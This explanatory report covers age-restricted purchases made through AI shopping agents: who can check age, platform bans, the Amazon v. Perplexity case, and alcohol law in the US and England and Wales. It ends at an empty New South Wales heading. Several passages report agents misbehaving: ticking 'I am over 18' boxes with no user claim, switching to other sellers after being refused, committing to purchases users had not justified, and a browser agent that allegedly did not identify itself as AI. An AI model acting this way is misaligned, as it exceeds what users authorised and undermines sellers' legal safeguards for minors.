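# Age-restricted purchases made through AI ordering and shopping agents

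## How an AI agent places an order, and where age can be checked

An age-restricted purchase is one that the law prohibits for people below a set age. The main examples are alcohol, tobacco, vapes, gambling and firearms, and the minimum age is usually 18 or 21, depending on the product and the place. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that acts for a user by comparing products, filling a cart and sometimes paying. *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Salesforce report that 8 percent of US shoppers use agents for purchases, and a Global Payments report that 39 percent of shoppers in China have made a purchase this way. The two reports may not measure the same thing, so the real gap could be smaller.

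Age rules developed for customers who buy in person at a till or place their own orders on a web page. An AI agent has no age, and several companies stand between the buyer and the product. Each company knows something different about the buyer.

### One order, from request to doorstep

Suppose a user asks an assistant on Thursday to order a bottle of gin, a dozen beers and some tonic, to arrive by Saturday. The user doesn't mention their age.

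The message goes to the operator, the business that deploys the agent and sets its instructions. The operator may have the user's birth date from sign-up, and may also have months of conversation from which it could guess the user's age. Some operators also set a minimum age. Meta opened its personal agent Muse only to people aged 18 and over (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026), and OpenAI set the same minimum for the wallet its agents pay with (Help Net Security, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, 2026). That minimum is too low for buying gin in the United States, where the buyer must be 21, and the shop doesn't learn that a user has met it unless the operator passes that on.

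The model developer is the company that trained the AI model the operator uses. OpenAI is both developer and operator, but the roles can also belong to different companies. Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* describes an assistant for the retailer Target that runs on Google's Gemini. A developer that only supplies the model usually sees little beyond the text the model processes, so its evidence of age is limited to hints, such as a mention of homework.

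The agent now picks a shop. The seller is the business that sells the goods and holds any licence the sale needs. It is usually also the merchant of record, which takes the payment and is legally the seller in the card transaction. The seller receives a name, an address and a basket, and may have an age check on file if the user is an existing customer. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, lists four requirements for a purchase by an agent: the merchant must know which agent is asking, the payment provider needs proof that the user authorised the purchase, the agent needs a way to pay without seeing the card number, and everyone needs a record of what happened. The list leaves out the buyer's age, which isn't needed for school supplies, one of the foundation's own examples, but the legality of a gin sale depends on it.

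The payment firm comes next. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or something similar. The card network then issues a substitute card number for the purchase. Stripe, which handles payments for Muse, issues a single-use virtual card limited to the approved purchase when a shop does not accept Stripe's own wallet. These steps are good evidence that the money is real and that someone who can unlock the device agreed to spend it, but poor evidence of age. The phone checks whether a face matches the one its owner enrolled and does not estimate age, and banks issue debit cards to teenagers.

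Some payment systems add a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised the agent to buy. Brannon (2026), in *How to prepare for and safeguard AI-driven online alcohol sales*, points out that the seller must still connect the order to a record of the user's age. Brannon runs operations at an e-commerce agency that advises online alcohol sellers, and so has a commercial interest, but the point holds because a sixteen-year-old can clearly authorise a purchase.

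The courier who delivers the order is the first party in the chain to see a person. The courier will ask for identification only if the seller has marked the box as age-restricted and booked a delivery service that includes an age check. Whoever opens the door can show a driving licence, even if they have never heard of the order.

### Four routes to the seller

An age check built into a seller's web page works only on orders placed through that page. Agents reach sellers by four routes, some of which bypass the page.

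The shortest route is through an assistant that the seller runs itself. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* gives two American examples: Amazon's Rufus, which can buy a product when its price falls to a set level, and Walmart's Sparky, which helps with ordering. This route is the easiest to control because the seller knows which of its products carry an age limit, has the customer's account, and can demand a check before any order exists. However, the company that runs the assistant does not always sell the goods. Amazon's Buy For Me feature sends a customer's payment and address details to another merchant, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Those details do not include what Amazon may know about the customer's age.

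A seller can instead put its own app inside a general assistant, as the delivery company DoorDash has done in ChatGPT. BetaNews' *DoorDash is bringing grocery shopping directly into ChatGPT* reports that the user links a DoorDash account, fills a cart by chatting, and then checks out through DoorDash. A handoff, where the agent stops and passes the order to the human to finish, is useful for age checks because the person goes through the seller's ordinary checkout and answers any questions the seller asks there. But a seller's app does not guarantee a handoff. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that OpenAI's agent, which the company calls a dot, can itself order groceries through plugins such as Instacart's.

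With in-assistant checkout, the user completes the purchase inside the assistant, through a connection the seller has agreed to. eWeek's *OpenAI, Instacart Launch Full Grocery Shopping Inside ChatGPT* described an early version that let Instacart customers sign in, review a cart and pay without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI pulled back from this in March 2026 and left checkout to the merchants. But by August 2026, shoppers could check out with Nike, Target, Walmart and other US retailers inside Google's AI Mode and its Gemini app, according to *Agentic Commerce* (Juodis, 2026). The seller's web page never loads during in-assistant checkout, so a pop-up on that page asking for a birth date never appears. Brannon calls such pop-ups "just decorative" in these cases. The seller can still check age, but only by using information sent through the connection or by having its own server reject the order.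 Google avoids the problem for now by excluding products that require ID from its AI Mode checkout.

The remaining route needs no agreement from the seller. A browser agent uses the seller's ordinary website as a person would, by reading pages and clicking. OpenAI's dots can sign in with passwords from the user's password manager, and may then appear to the site as a returning customer with a long history and no past problems. The age pop-up does load on this route, but the agent answers it. The agent may tick "I am over 18" because of something the user said or only to reach the next page, and the seller cannot tell which.

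Browser agents often get stopped. When Reuters gave Muse $200 in November 2026 to buy presents for five fictional relatives, the agent got stuck at the point of purchase 11 times. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* distinguishes deliberate blocks, such as Amazon's, from accidental ones, in which a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from software) stops an agent that the site would have allowed. Neither kind should count as protection for minors. A CAPTCHA stops an adult's order for printer paper as readily as a child's order for vodka, and an agent that gets past one has shown nothing about its user.

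Blocking may even make matters worse. In the Reuters test, Muse tried and failed three times to buy a skincare set from the cosmetics chain Ulta, then completed a purchase at Sephora instead. Switching sellers is sensible for skincare, but an agent that did so after every refused alcohol order would end up at the seller with the weakest check, even though nobody had asked it to look for one. This is an inference, since Reuters ordered nothing age-restricted, but a seller with strict checks has reason to worry about it.

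### The kinds of age check, and how each goes wrong

Self-declaration accepts the visitor's own statement of age, such as a ticked box or a typed birth date. It can fail because people can lie without consequence. Brannon writes that the boxes "record a claim" and leave the actual checking for later. An AI agent adds another problem because it may tick the box without any person having made a claim about their age.

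To verify age, the seller scans an identity document or compares the buyer's details with a trusted record. Minors who pass the check usually do so with genuine evidence that belongs to somebody else. For example, a teenager who types in a parent's name, address and birth date will match the record exactly. Forged documents are a smaller problem. The check can also wrongly reject adults who have no suitable document or have recently changed their name.

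Age estimation systems guess a person's age from their face, voice or behaviour, with a margin of error. If a system is commonly wrong by three years in either direction, a seller that sets the pass mark at 18 will admit a fair number of 16-year-olds and turn away some 20-year-olds. Raising the pass mark to 25 keeps out nearly all minors but sends most customers between 18 and 24 to a second check. The seller can choose which error to make more often but can't avoid errors entirely. Estimation also requires observing the person, and an agent at a checkout has no face to assess. If the agent's operator guesses age from an account's conversations, the result will be a blend of everyone who uses the account.

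An age credential is a digitally signed statement about a person's age or birth date that a seller can check. The signature shows that the statement is genuine and unaltered, but not who is holding the phone, and the credential can be no more reliable than the issuer's original check. Credentials suit agents because software can present one far more easily than it can present a face. *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Ben Leventhal, who founded a restaurant rewards company, expects people or their agents to carry an "identity payload". However, if an agent can present the credential without asking its owner each time, anyone who can give the agent an instruction can pass an age check using the owner's credential.

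The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group quoted in Fortune (2026), objects that every age-check method makes users hand over sensitive personal information that ties their offline identity to their online activity. This seems right for document and face scans but too strong for a ticked box. A credential that shows only that the buyer is over 21 reveals very little to the seller, although its issuer still had to see the evidence. The objection is also weaker for ordering gin than for reading a website, because a seller of gin needs the buyer's name and address anyway.

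### Three places for a check

Age can be checked at the seller's checkout, at delivery, or in the agent. A check at checkout covers the buyer, a check at delivery covers the person receiving the order, and only a check in the agent can cover the person giving the instruction. The difference hardly matters in a household where everyone is an adult, but it can matter in a family with children. For example, a British family might share one supermarket account and one assistant, both in the name of the mother, who is 44 and whose age the supermarket verified last year. If a tablet in the kitchen stays signed in, anyone in the family can use it to give the assistant instructions.

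| What happens | Who is buying, on the seller's record | Who gives the instruction | Who receives | Where a check could find the minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother orders gin and is out when it comes | Mother, 44 | Mother, 44 | Son, 16 | Delivery |
| The son orders gin on the tablet; his grandfather opens the door | Mother, 44 | Son, 16 | Grandfather, 71 | The agent |
| The son opens his own account with a false birth date; his sister opens the door | Son, wrongly recorded as an adult | Son, 16 | Sister, 22 | Checkout or the agent |

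In the grandfather's case, the answer to each of the three questions is a different person. A sixteen-year-old orders gin, and both conventional checks work as intended without preventing it. The supermarket's record is accurate, and the courier looks at a man of 71 before handing over the box.

The payment step might catch the gin order, depending on where the request for approval appears. If the request goes to the mother's phone and lists the items, as the approval in ChatGPT Wallet does, she might notice the gin. With Muse, according to Stripe, the user approves the total in the chat. If a family shared that chat on the kitchen tablet, the son could approve the total himself, unless another step required his mother.

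Age is also hardest to check well at the agent, because the evidence is a line of text from a signed-in session and sometimes no person is present. JD Supra's *When AI Clicks "Pay"* describes systems in which the user sets conditions in advance and the purchase goes through when they are met, without a further human decision. OpenAI expects its users will eventually approve purchases in advance by category, spending limit or period, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. A mother could then approve "groceries, up to £100 a week" in March and not be asked about the gin her son adds in June. UK payment rules currently limit this because they require active consent at the point of sale, as Downes explains in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*. That consent involves a person in the order but doesn't establish their age.

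## Deciding whether the agent may handle the product

An operator can avoid most of these problems by barring its agent from handling age-restricted products. OpenAI and Google have each done this for some of their shopping features, but it isn't clear that they have for all of them, so a user who can't buy gin through one feature may be able to buy it through another from the same company.

### The bans at OpenAI and Google

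OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026), updated on September 29, bar alcoholic drinks above 0.5 percent alcohol by volume, tobacco, nicotine products such as vapes and pouches, real-money gambling, firearms and ammunition. Whether they bar certain knives, batons and crossbows depends on local law. The list changes from time to time. The September version has an entry for smoking and vaping accessories that an earlier version lacked.

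The user's age doesn't affect whether the agent may handle a product. In the Thursday order from the previous section, the agent can't handle the gin or the beers whether the customer is 50 or 15, but it can keep the tonic in the order.

The policies cover "product listings and merchant participation" in OpenAI's shopping features. They set which goods a seller may list there, but an OpenAI agent might also buy goods that aren't listed there. This difference has mattered more since March 2026, when OpenAI changed where its users pay.

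OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT*, the feature let US users buy single items from Etsy sellers inside the chat, with more than a million Shopify merchants to follow. It lasted about six months. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* reports that checkout moved into sellers' own apps within ChatGPT or back to their websites. Walmart's new app, for example, links the customer's Walmart account and takes Walmart's own payments, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). OpenAI said it made the change because Instant Checkout had not given merchants enough flexibility, according to RetailWire.

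Age was not part of that explanation, but the change probably helped age checks by sending buyers back to the seller's own checkout, where the seller also learns more about them. Riskified, which sells fraud-detection software, tested Instant Checkout and found that 34 percent of the data its kind of model normally uses was missing, according to The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways*. Some orders that a good fraud system should have declined went through. Riskified has a commercial interest in this finding, but a seller that matches buyers against trusted records would have had reason to worry about the same missing data.

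Google's rule is narrower. *Prepare your Merchant Center account*, the company's guide for sellers, makes items "requiring ID verification" ineligible for in-assistant checkout and gives alcohol and tobacco as examples. A separate entry excludes weapons and anything else that Google's general shopping policy blocks. It is unclear whether the first entry covers products that have a legal minimum age but no rule that the seller must see ID. Because Google labels that entry "Age restricted", a cautious seller would leave such products out too.

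### Google's two product settings

Sellers use two settings in their product data to tell Google which products an assistant may handle. The checkout setting is opt-in, so Google treats a product as ineligible for in-assistant checkout if the seller leaves the setting blank. The cart setting governs cart transfer, in which the assistant fills a cart and passes it to the seller's site. This setting is opt-out, so once a seller has switched on cart transfer, every product Google has approved for its free listings is eligible unless the seller marks it ineligible.

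| Checkout setting | Cart setting | Result for a bottle of gin that Google has approved for free listings |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or FALSE | Blank or TRUE | The assistant can put it in a cart, and the buyer finishes on the seller's site |
| Blank or FALSE | FALSE | The assistant can neither sell it nor put it in a transferred cart |
| TRUE | Either | The seller has offered it for in-assistant checkout, against Google's rules |

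It seems that a restricted product can still be included in a transferred cart even if the seller excludes it from checkout. Google's list of restrictions mentions only checkout, and one of the sample products in its guide has checkout turned off and cart transfer turned on. The sample has no name or category, so it doesn't show whether this applies to alcohol. Products must also be approved for free listings, which should exclude those that Google's shopping policy blocks, such as weapons. But a wine shop that has approved listings, has switched on cart transfer and has never changed the cart setting should assume that its bottles are eligible.

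Cart transfer is a handoff, so it does not bypass an age check that the seller runs at payment. It may bypass a pop-up on the home page or product page, because a transferred cart may skip both pages. A seller with no other check should set the cart setting to FALSE for restricted products until it has moved the check to payment. The seller can test for the problem by transferring a cart that contains a restricted product.

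Stripe's *Catalog feed* also lets a seller mark a product as discovery-only, which means agents can find and show it but must send the buyer to the product's page to purchase. This is safer than a transferred cart for a seller that checks age on the product page.

### What the bans leave uncovered

Browser agents are the largest gap. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), which applies to the company's own browser agent, doesn't list banned products. It requires users to be at least 18 and to follow the law when they use the agent for regulated activities. An adult who lawfully orders gin from a licensed shop breaks neither rule. OpenAI's written policies therefore keep gin out of its shopping listings but allow its browser agent to buy the same bottle from the shop's website, though the model may still refuse in practice.

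ChatGPT Wallet makes age-restricted purchases easier because its substitute card numbers work at sellers' existing checkouts. The Paypers lists limits on the user's age, country, subscription and card, but none on products.

Google similarly offers both in-assistant checkout and what it calls agentic checkout, which buys on the seller's own website at the customer's direction. The exclusion for items that need ID appears in the guide to in-assistant checkout, and an operator or seller shouldn't assume that it also applies to agentic checkout.

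Sellers' own assistants also fall outside these bans, because a shop that runs its own assistant sets its own product list, subject to the law. The Riskified report describes Amazon's Rufus, Walmart's Sparky and Ask Macy's as leaving the final approval to the customer. That approval is a weaker safeguard for Rufus's price-triggered purchases, because the person who gave it may be away from the screen when the order is placed. Spending limits don't prevent age-restricted purchases either. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), but many bottles of gin cost less than $50.

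OpenAI's commerce policies don't define a "shopping experience", so it is unclear whether the alcohol ban covers a basket that a user fills in DoorDash's app inside ChatGPT, or one that OpenAI's agent fills through Instacart's plugin. A delivery company that sells alcohol on its own site should get an answer from OpenAI before it offers the same catalogue through ChatGPT. Until then, the safe course is to hide alcohol from the assistant and offer it at the company's own checkout.

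### Sellers that keep agents out

A seller can also refuse the agent. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September 2026 and had earlier stopped Elon Musk's Grok Bot from placing orders. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has nevertheless left open the possibility of partnerships on the right commercial terms. eBay, Kohl's and United Airlines restrict or block some agent activity. Gap and Coach let agents browse their catalogues but not buy. Walmart and Sephora admit selected agents.

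Some sites block agents because of a supplier's default setting. According to Engadget, since September 15, new sites that use Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, have blocked users' agents on pages with advertisements unless the owner changes the setting.

Security, fraud and commercial control are the usual reasons for these blocks. They stop agents from buying unrestricted products such as tonic as well as restricted ones such as gin, so a seller of restricted goods would do better to recognise the agent and then apply different rules to each kind of product. OpenAI's guidance to businesses helps with the first step by recommending that sellers set up their firewalls to recognise agents' signed requests. Shopify's checkout tools let compatible browser agents submit an order after the buyer confirms it, and return control to the buyer for required authentication steps. If a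 seller could make its age check one of those steps, the agent could do the shopping but the buyer would still have to complete the check.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whether a seller can use the courts to keep agents out. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. Amazon claimed that Perplexity had thereby violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Amazon had already tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist demand, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

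On March 9, 2026, a federal district court in California granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The court reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission regardless of what Amazon's customers had allowed, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold eight days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

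The appeals court threw out the injunction on August 4. It held that the user, with the help of Perplexity's tool, is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had ruled on the question before. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision weakened site owners' ability to set terms for agents that enter their systems. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit remains unresolved.

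The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction under laws against hacking, and it did not order any shop to serve an agent. Amazon blocked Muse the following month. For now, sellers in the Ninth Circuit's territory have a much weaker hacking claim against the company behind a browser agent, so a seller that wants to stop agents from buying its alcohol should have its checkout reject the order rather than rely on its terms of use.

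The court was deciding only who had accessed a computer. Even if the user is the one visiting the site, its decision doesn't establish that an "I am over 18" box ticked by the agent is the user's own statement.

### Is a blanket ban the right answer?

A blanket ban has several advantages. The operator doesn't need evidence of anyone's age or a table of state and national laws, and doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement, which is still uneven in shopping tasks.

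Visa tested 22 models from 12 laboratories on 15 shopping challenges, such as choosing a television for a customer who leaves some requirements unsaid. A model passed if it drew out the customer's needs and then either made a justified purchase or declined to buy because nothing met those needs. The models failed 42.8 percent of runs, and 54 percent of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. About 23 percent of all runs therefore ended in a purchase the model should not have made or had not learned enough to justify. The best model passed 82.2 percent of its runs and the worst 28.9 percent.

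These failures are relevant to age-restricted products, even though Visa has not yet tested checkout and televisions have no minimum age, because users tend to leave their age unstated. *EComAgentBench* (2026), another test of shopping agents, found that success fell from 51.8 to 27.2 percent as the number of unstated requirements grew. Agents missed 12 to 31 percent of the requirements stated in the request and 29 to 55 percent of those they could learn only by asking. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) found that models often commit to purchases when people would not. An operator that relies on its model to notice that gin is restricted and then ask the user's age should expect it to fail fairly often. A fixed product filter outside the model avoids this weakness but still depends on correct product labels.

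A ban would prevent adults from using agents to buy products they can lawfully buy. For now, it would affect few adults, because few people buy anything through agents. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents make 0.4 percent of transactions worldwide and 0.2 percent by value. The research firm eMarketer forecasts that US online retail sales completed entirely by agents will total $1.44 billion in 2026 and $1.76 billion in 2028. McKinsey and the trade group ICSC project up to $1 trillion by 2030. Two years of growth could hardly explain the difference, and the larger forecast probably includes many purchases that an agent influences but a person completes.

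The more serious objection is that a ban may move orders to places with weaker checks. An adult whose assistant refuses to order gin may order from the shop's website instead, in which case nothing is lost, or may use a browser agent. A sixteen-year-old has the same two choices. It is unclear how often either happens, but the possible switch to browser agents counts against how the bans are now written. They block checkout inside the assistant, where the seller at least knows that an agent is ordering, but still allow orders through a browser agent, where the seller may not know.

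A ban on completing the purchase is easier to defend than a ban on helping with it. If the agent finds the gin, fills the cart and hands over to the shopper at the seller's checkout, the seller's age check still applies and the purchase takes an adult only a minute or two longer. Most shoppers seem to want to review the purchase anyway. In a survey by the identity company Okta, 67 percent said they were unlikely to let an agent finish a purchase without reviewing it first, and PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* reports that 6 percent would let an agent buy on its own. OpenAI's listing ban rules out even this help within its shopping features, whereas Google's settings appear to allow it.

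### A decision procedure for operators

1. Before the agent chooses a seller, compare each product with a fixed list of restricted categories for the delivery address. Treat a product with missing or doubtful data as restricted.
2. Separate the restricted items from the rest of the order, so that the tonic doesn't have to wait for a decision about the gin.
3. Check the current rules of every platform the order would pass through. If one of them bars the product, tell the user and stop. Do not let the agent retry through a browser.
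4. Find out whether the seller accepts agents for this product. If it refuses, stop there too, and don't send the agent to look for a more lenient shop.
5. If the platform and the seller both allow it, let the agent prepare the order and hand it to the user before the first question about age.
6. Let the agent complete the purchase itself only if the law for that product permits it and the seller has its own way of checking the buyer's age that does not depend on the agent's answer.

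## Alcohol: rules that differ on whether to check at sale or at delivery

Whether an agent can lawfully complete an alcohol order depends largely on when somebody has to check the buyer's age. The agent can handle every step before a check at the door without affecting it, but if the seller relies on a check when the order is placed, the agent may answer it instead of the buyer. American states, England and Wales, and New South Wales in Australia require the check at different stages, and the rule in England and Wales is easy to get wrong.

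### The United States

The Twenty-first Amendment to the US Constitution, which ended Prohibition in 1933, also forbids bringing alcohol into a state against that state's laws. Each state therefore licenses sellers and writes its own delivery rules. The states share a minimum age of 21 because Congress decided in 1984 to withhold highway money from any state that set a lower one, but they never had to agree on how sellers should check a buyer's age.

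Brannon points out that the rules for an order depend on the seller's licence, the buyer's location and the method of pickup or delivery. A local wine shop may be able to deliver under its retail licence, whereas a winery in another state generally needs a shipping permit from the buyer's state. This matters for agents because choosing the seller is one of the first things they do. An agent that switches from a shop in Houston to a winery in Oregon to save $4 a bottle also changes which licence applies and replaces the shop's driver with a parcel carrier, perhaps without the buyer realising.

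According to Brannon, the Texas rule for shops that sell alcohol for drinking elsewhere requires them to look at the customer's ID and also scan it electronically. The Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission will start disciplining businesses over this on September 1, 2027, but the duty may apply earlier, so a shop would be unwise to treat scanning as optional until then. An agent can't do this step for its user because it has no card to scan, and a photograph of a licence that the user saved months ago doesn't show who is ordering today. If the rule covers a delivered order, someone has to scan the card at the door.

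In Louisiana, according to Brannon, the age check takes place at the door, where someone must also sign for the order. The state requires sellers or carriers to keep the records for two or three years, depending on which of them makes the delivery. An agent can place the order, but a person must still sign for it. The signature doesn't show who asked for the wine, so if the grandfather from the earlier example signed for his grandson's order, the seller would have a complete record of a delivery to a 71-year-old man.

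Brannon cites no statute for either state, so a seller should confirm these rules with the state regulators before building a checkout around them. In Texas, the seller should also ask which licences and deliveries the scanning rule covers.

### Selling to a child in England and Wales

In England and Wales, section 146 of the *Licensing Act 2003* makes it an offence to sell alcohol to anyone under 18. Sellers who believed the buyer was an adult have a defence if they had taken "all reasonable steps" to establish the buyer's age, or if nobody could reasonably have suspected from the buyer's appearance that the buyer was under 18. Sellers have taken all reasonable steps if they asked the individual for evidence of age and the evidence would have convinced a reasonable person. Sellers charged because of somebody else's act, such as an employee's, have a defence if they show that they exercised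 all due diligence. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own licensing laws.

Parliament wrote these defences with a shop counter in mind. An online seller can't see the buyer, so relying on appearance would be rash. An agent weakens the other defence, which requires the seller to have asked "the individual" for evidence, because it is doubtful that the seller has asked any individual when an agent ticks the age box. A seller that checked the account holder against trusted records last year is in a much better position. But in the family with the kitchen tablet, the seller checked the mother and her son is now placing the order, and the Act doesn't settle which of them is the buyer.

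Asking buyers to declare their own age was a poor defence even before AI agents could shop for them. The Retail of Alcohol Standards Group's *Guidance for online retailers of alcohol* (2022), which a panel of UK retailers produced with trading standards officers, warns that just asking for a birth date is unlikely to be enough. It also tells sellers not to treat credit card payment as proof of age, because people under 18 can get prepaid cards. The group recommends an independent age check when the customer opens an account or places an order.

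A conviction under section 146 can bring an unlimited fine and may put the licence at risk. Business Companion's *Alcohol*, a guide from the Chartered Trading Standards Institute, describes a separate offence of selling unlawfully to under-18s at the same premises on two or more occasions within three months. The police or trading standards can then stop alcohol sales there for 48 to 336 hours as an alternative to prosecution, and after a conviction a court can suspend the licence for up to three months. Repeat orders increase this risk. If an agent reorders every week for a 16-year-old, the seller could make a second sale within seven days without anyone making a new decision.

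### Must the seller check again at the door?

The Act requires the age check at the point of sale, or where the seller sets the goods aside for the customer, not at delivery. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the Act, explains this in its consultation paper *Alcohol licensing* (2024). Brannon writes that UK law requires online sellers to verify the recipient's age at delivery. The Act does not, although a separate licensing condition can still require a driver to ask for ID.

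Under section 151 of the Act, a person who works on the licensed premises commits an offence by knowingly delivering alcohol sold there to someone under 18. A person with authority to prevent such a delivery also commits an offence by knowingly allowing someone else to make it. But neither offence applies to deliveries to the buyer's home or workplace. The Act's explanatory notes give the example of a child who answers the door at home and signs for his father's order. This exception would make little sense if the Act required the driver to check every recipient's age.

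The delivery offence mainly matters when the wine goes somewhere else. If a father has six bottles sent to a picnic in the park and the driver knowingly hands them to his 15-year-old daughter, the exception doesn't apply. An agent that changes a delivery address can therefore change who may legally receive the order, and it should tell the user when it does.

Parliament has written stricter rules for other goods. The Home Office consultation contrasts alcohol with bladed articles, such as knives. A retailer that sends bladed articles to a home must have an agreement with a delivery company, and the company must ensure that nobody under 18 receives the package. The government asked whether alcohol should have a similar rule, which suggests that it did not already have one.

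Under the conditions of every alcohol licence, the business must have an age verification policy that requires anyone who appears to be under 18 to show identification before being "served" alcohol. According to Home Office guidance quoted by the Retail of Alcohol Standards Group, a customer who orders online is served when the alcohol physically arrives. A driver must therefore ask a customer who looks 16 for ID, even if the seller has already run an online check.

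The group concludes that a seller has no legal duty to verify age at the door if it has already confirmed that the buyer is an adult and delivers to the buyer's home, workplace or chosen safe place. It is less clear what the policy requires when the buyer's child answers the door, since section 151 permits handing the alcohol to the child. Refusing to hand it over is safer. If the seller made no earlier check, delivery is its last chance to make one, and the group advises giving the alcohol only to the buyer in person.

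Wine merchants' practice fits this reading. About 80 percent of deliveries by the group's online specialists go to a safe place the customer has chosen, such as a porch, where there may be nobody whose age can be checked. Brannon's version of the law would make most of that business unlawful. The group regards the risk as low because these customers are typically professionals aged 45 or over, and because teenagers tend to want alcohol sooner than the merchants deliver it. That seems plausible for account holders, but less so for a teenager who uses a parent's agent.

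### When the sale happens, and who needs the licence

Sellers that check age between the order and dispatch face a smaller problem, which is whether the check comes before the sale. Under section 190 of the Act, a sale takes place where the seller sets the alcohol aside for the customer, which for an online order is usually the warehouse. The Retail of Alcohol Standards Group concludes that the sale happens when staff pick the bottles, not at checkout, so an overnight check before the bottles leave the warehouse would be in time. But section 190 is about where a sale takes place, not when, and the Home Office guidance treats an online sale as made when the customer orders. A seller can avoid the dispute by finishing the check before it accepts the order.

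Section 190 also helps show whether an operator needs a licence. In an example from the Home Office guidance, a call centre that takes orders for alcohol doesn't need a licence, but the warehouse that selects and sends the bottles does. An operator whose agent only passes an order to a licensed wine shop looks much like the call centre.

But if the operator takes the customer's money and then buys the wine from a shop, the Retail of Alcohol Standards Group classes it as an intermediary, which makes its own retail sale and needs its own licence. An operator that doesn't want to become a licensed alcohol retailer should therefore leave the shop as merchant of record.

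The group's advice on call centres also suits agents. The group advises licence holders either to require the call centre by contract to check age and pass on the evidence, or to have it warn customers that their age has yet to be checked and that the driver will not hand over the alcohol if they are challenged and cannot prove their age. An agent could include the same warning in its order confirmation, which would at least stop users from assuming that the agent has dealt with the age check.

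### What the government decided about remote sales

The consultation ran from January 24 to March 30, 2024. It offered a choice between leaving the law unchanged, amending the Act to require checks both at sale and at delivery, and recommending the additional check through guidance. The options also covered checks for drunkenness and proxy purchases.

The Home Office's *Licensing Act 2003: Age verification and remote sales consultation responses* reports that, of the 251 people and organisations that responded in full, 49 percent thought the Act did not adequately cover age checks in remote sales and 31 percent thought it did. Some opponents of a change worried about delivery models that depend on leaving goods in a safe place. The government said the subject needed further work and that it would not change the Act "at this point in time".

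The sale-based rule therefore remained in place. Business Companion's guide, updated in November 2026, still advises online sellers to have an effective system for verifying the age of potential buyers and mentions no general duty to check at delivery. The consultation was mostly about couriers and apps. Its questions covered about ten ways of getting alcohol to a customer, but not software that places the order.

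### Digital proof of age

The government did change the law on what counts as proof of age. Previously, the identification required by a seller's age verification policy had to carry a photograph, a birth date and either a hologram or an ultraviolet mark, which in practice meant a physical document. An amending order came into force on September 15, 2026, according to the law firm TLT's *Digital age verification now in force* (2026). Licensed businesses in England and Wales may now accept digital proof instead, but don't have to.

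A seller must meet several conditions to accept a digital proof of age. The government's Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA) set them out in *Enabling the use of digital verification services for alcohol age checks* (2026) when ministers laid the order before Parliament. The seller needs an agreement with a provider on the government's register. A registered provider, though not necessarily the same one, must have verified the customer's identity to at least a "medium" level of confidence, a grade in the government's standards for these services. The seller's provider must be able to confirm whether the customer is old enough and whether the proof belongs to the person presenting it. The seller has to check all this electronically, because staff can't tell a real proof from a good copy just by looking at a phone screen.

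The order doesn't allow age estimation, and OfDIA's *How digital verification services can be used to support alcohol purchases* (2026) says licence holders may not use it for alcohol sales even as a test. TLT adds that some businesses will need to change their licences before they can accept digital proof of age. A condition that lists physical documents as "the only forms of acceptable ID" would still rule out digital proof, but one that lists documents that "may be acceptable" would not.

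Biometric Update's *UK pubs can legally accept digital ID for age assurance* (2026) reports that 46 providers were on the register when the order took effect, but that most premises still lacked the training and equipment to use them.

How the order applies to remote sales is less obvious. At the door, it should work much as it does in a pub. The Home Office had promised that customers could use a digital identity wherever the rules called for physical ID, which includes when a driver asks a young-looking customer for proof of age. The seller would need an agreement with a registered provider, and the driver would need a device that can read the proof.

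The old hologram rule applied to people who appeared to be under 18, and an online seller can't see how old a customer appears, so the rule was never the main obstacle at an online checkout. Retailers were already checking account holders against electronic records. A digital proof from a registered provider would be good evidence for the "all reasonable steps" defence, and the published conditions don't limit it to face-to-face sales. But OfDIA's guidance is written for staff serving customers in person. It requires some supervision even of self-service tills, because staff still have to prevent proxy purchases and refuse drunk customers, and a website has no such supervisor.

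OfDIA also says that only registered services may carry out the digital age checks described in the order. An online seller that uses an unregistered company to match names and birth dates should ask its licensing authority whether this statement affects it. Switching to a registered provider would remove the need to ask.

An agent can ask for a digital proof, but the customer should still have to pick up the phone and approve the check.

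### Same-day delivery in New South Wales

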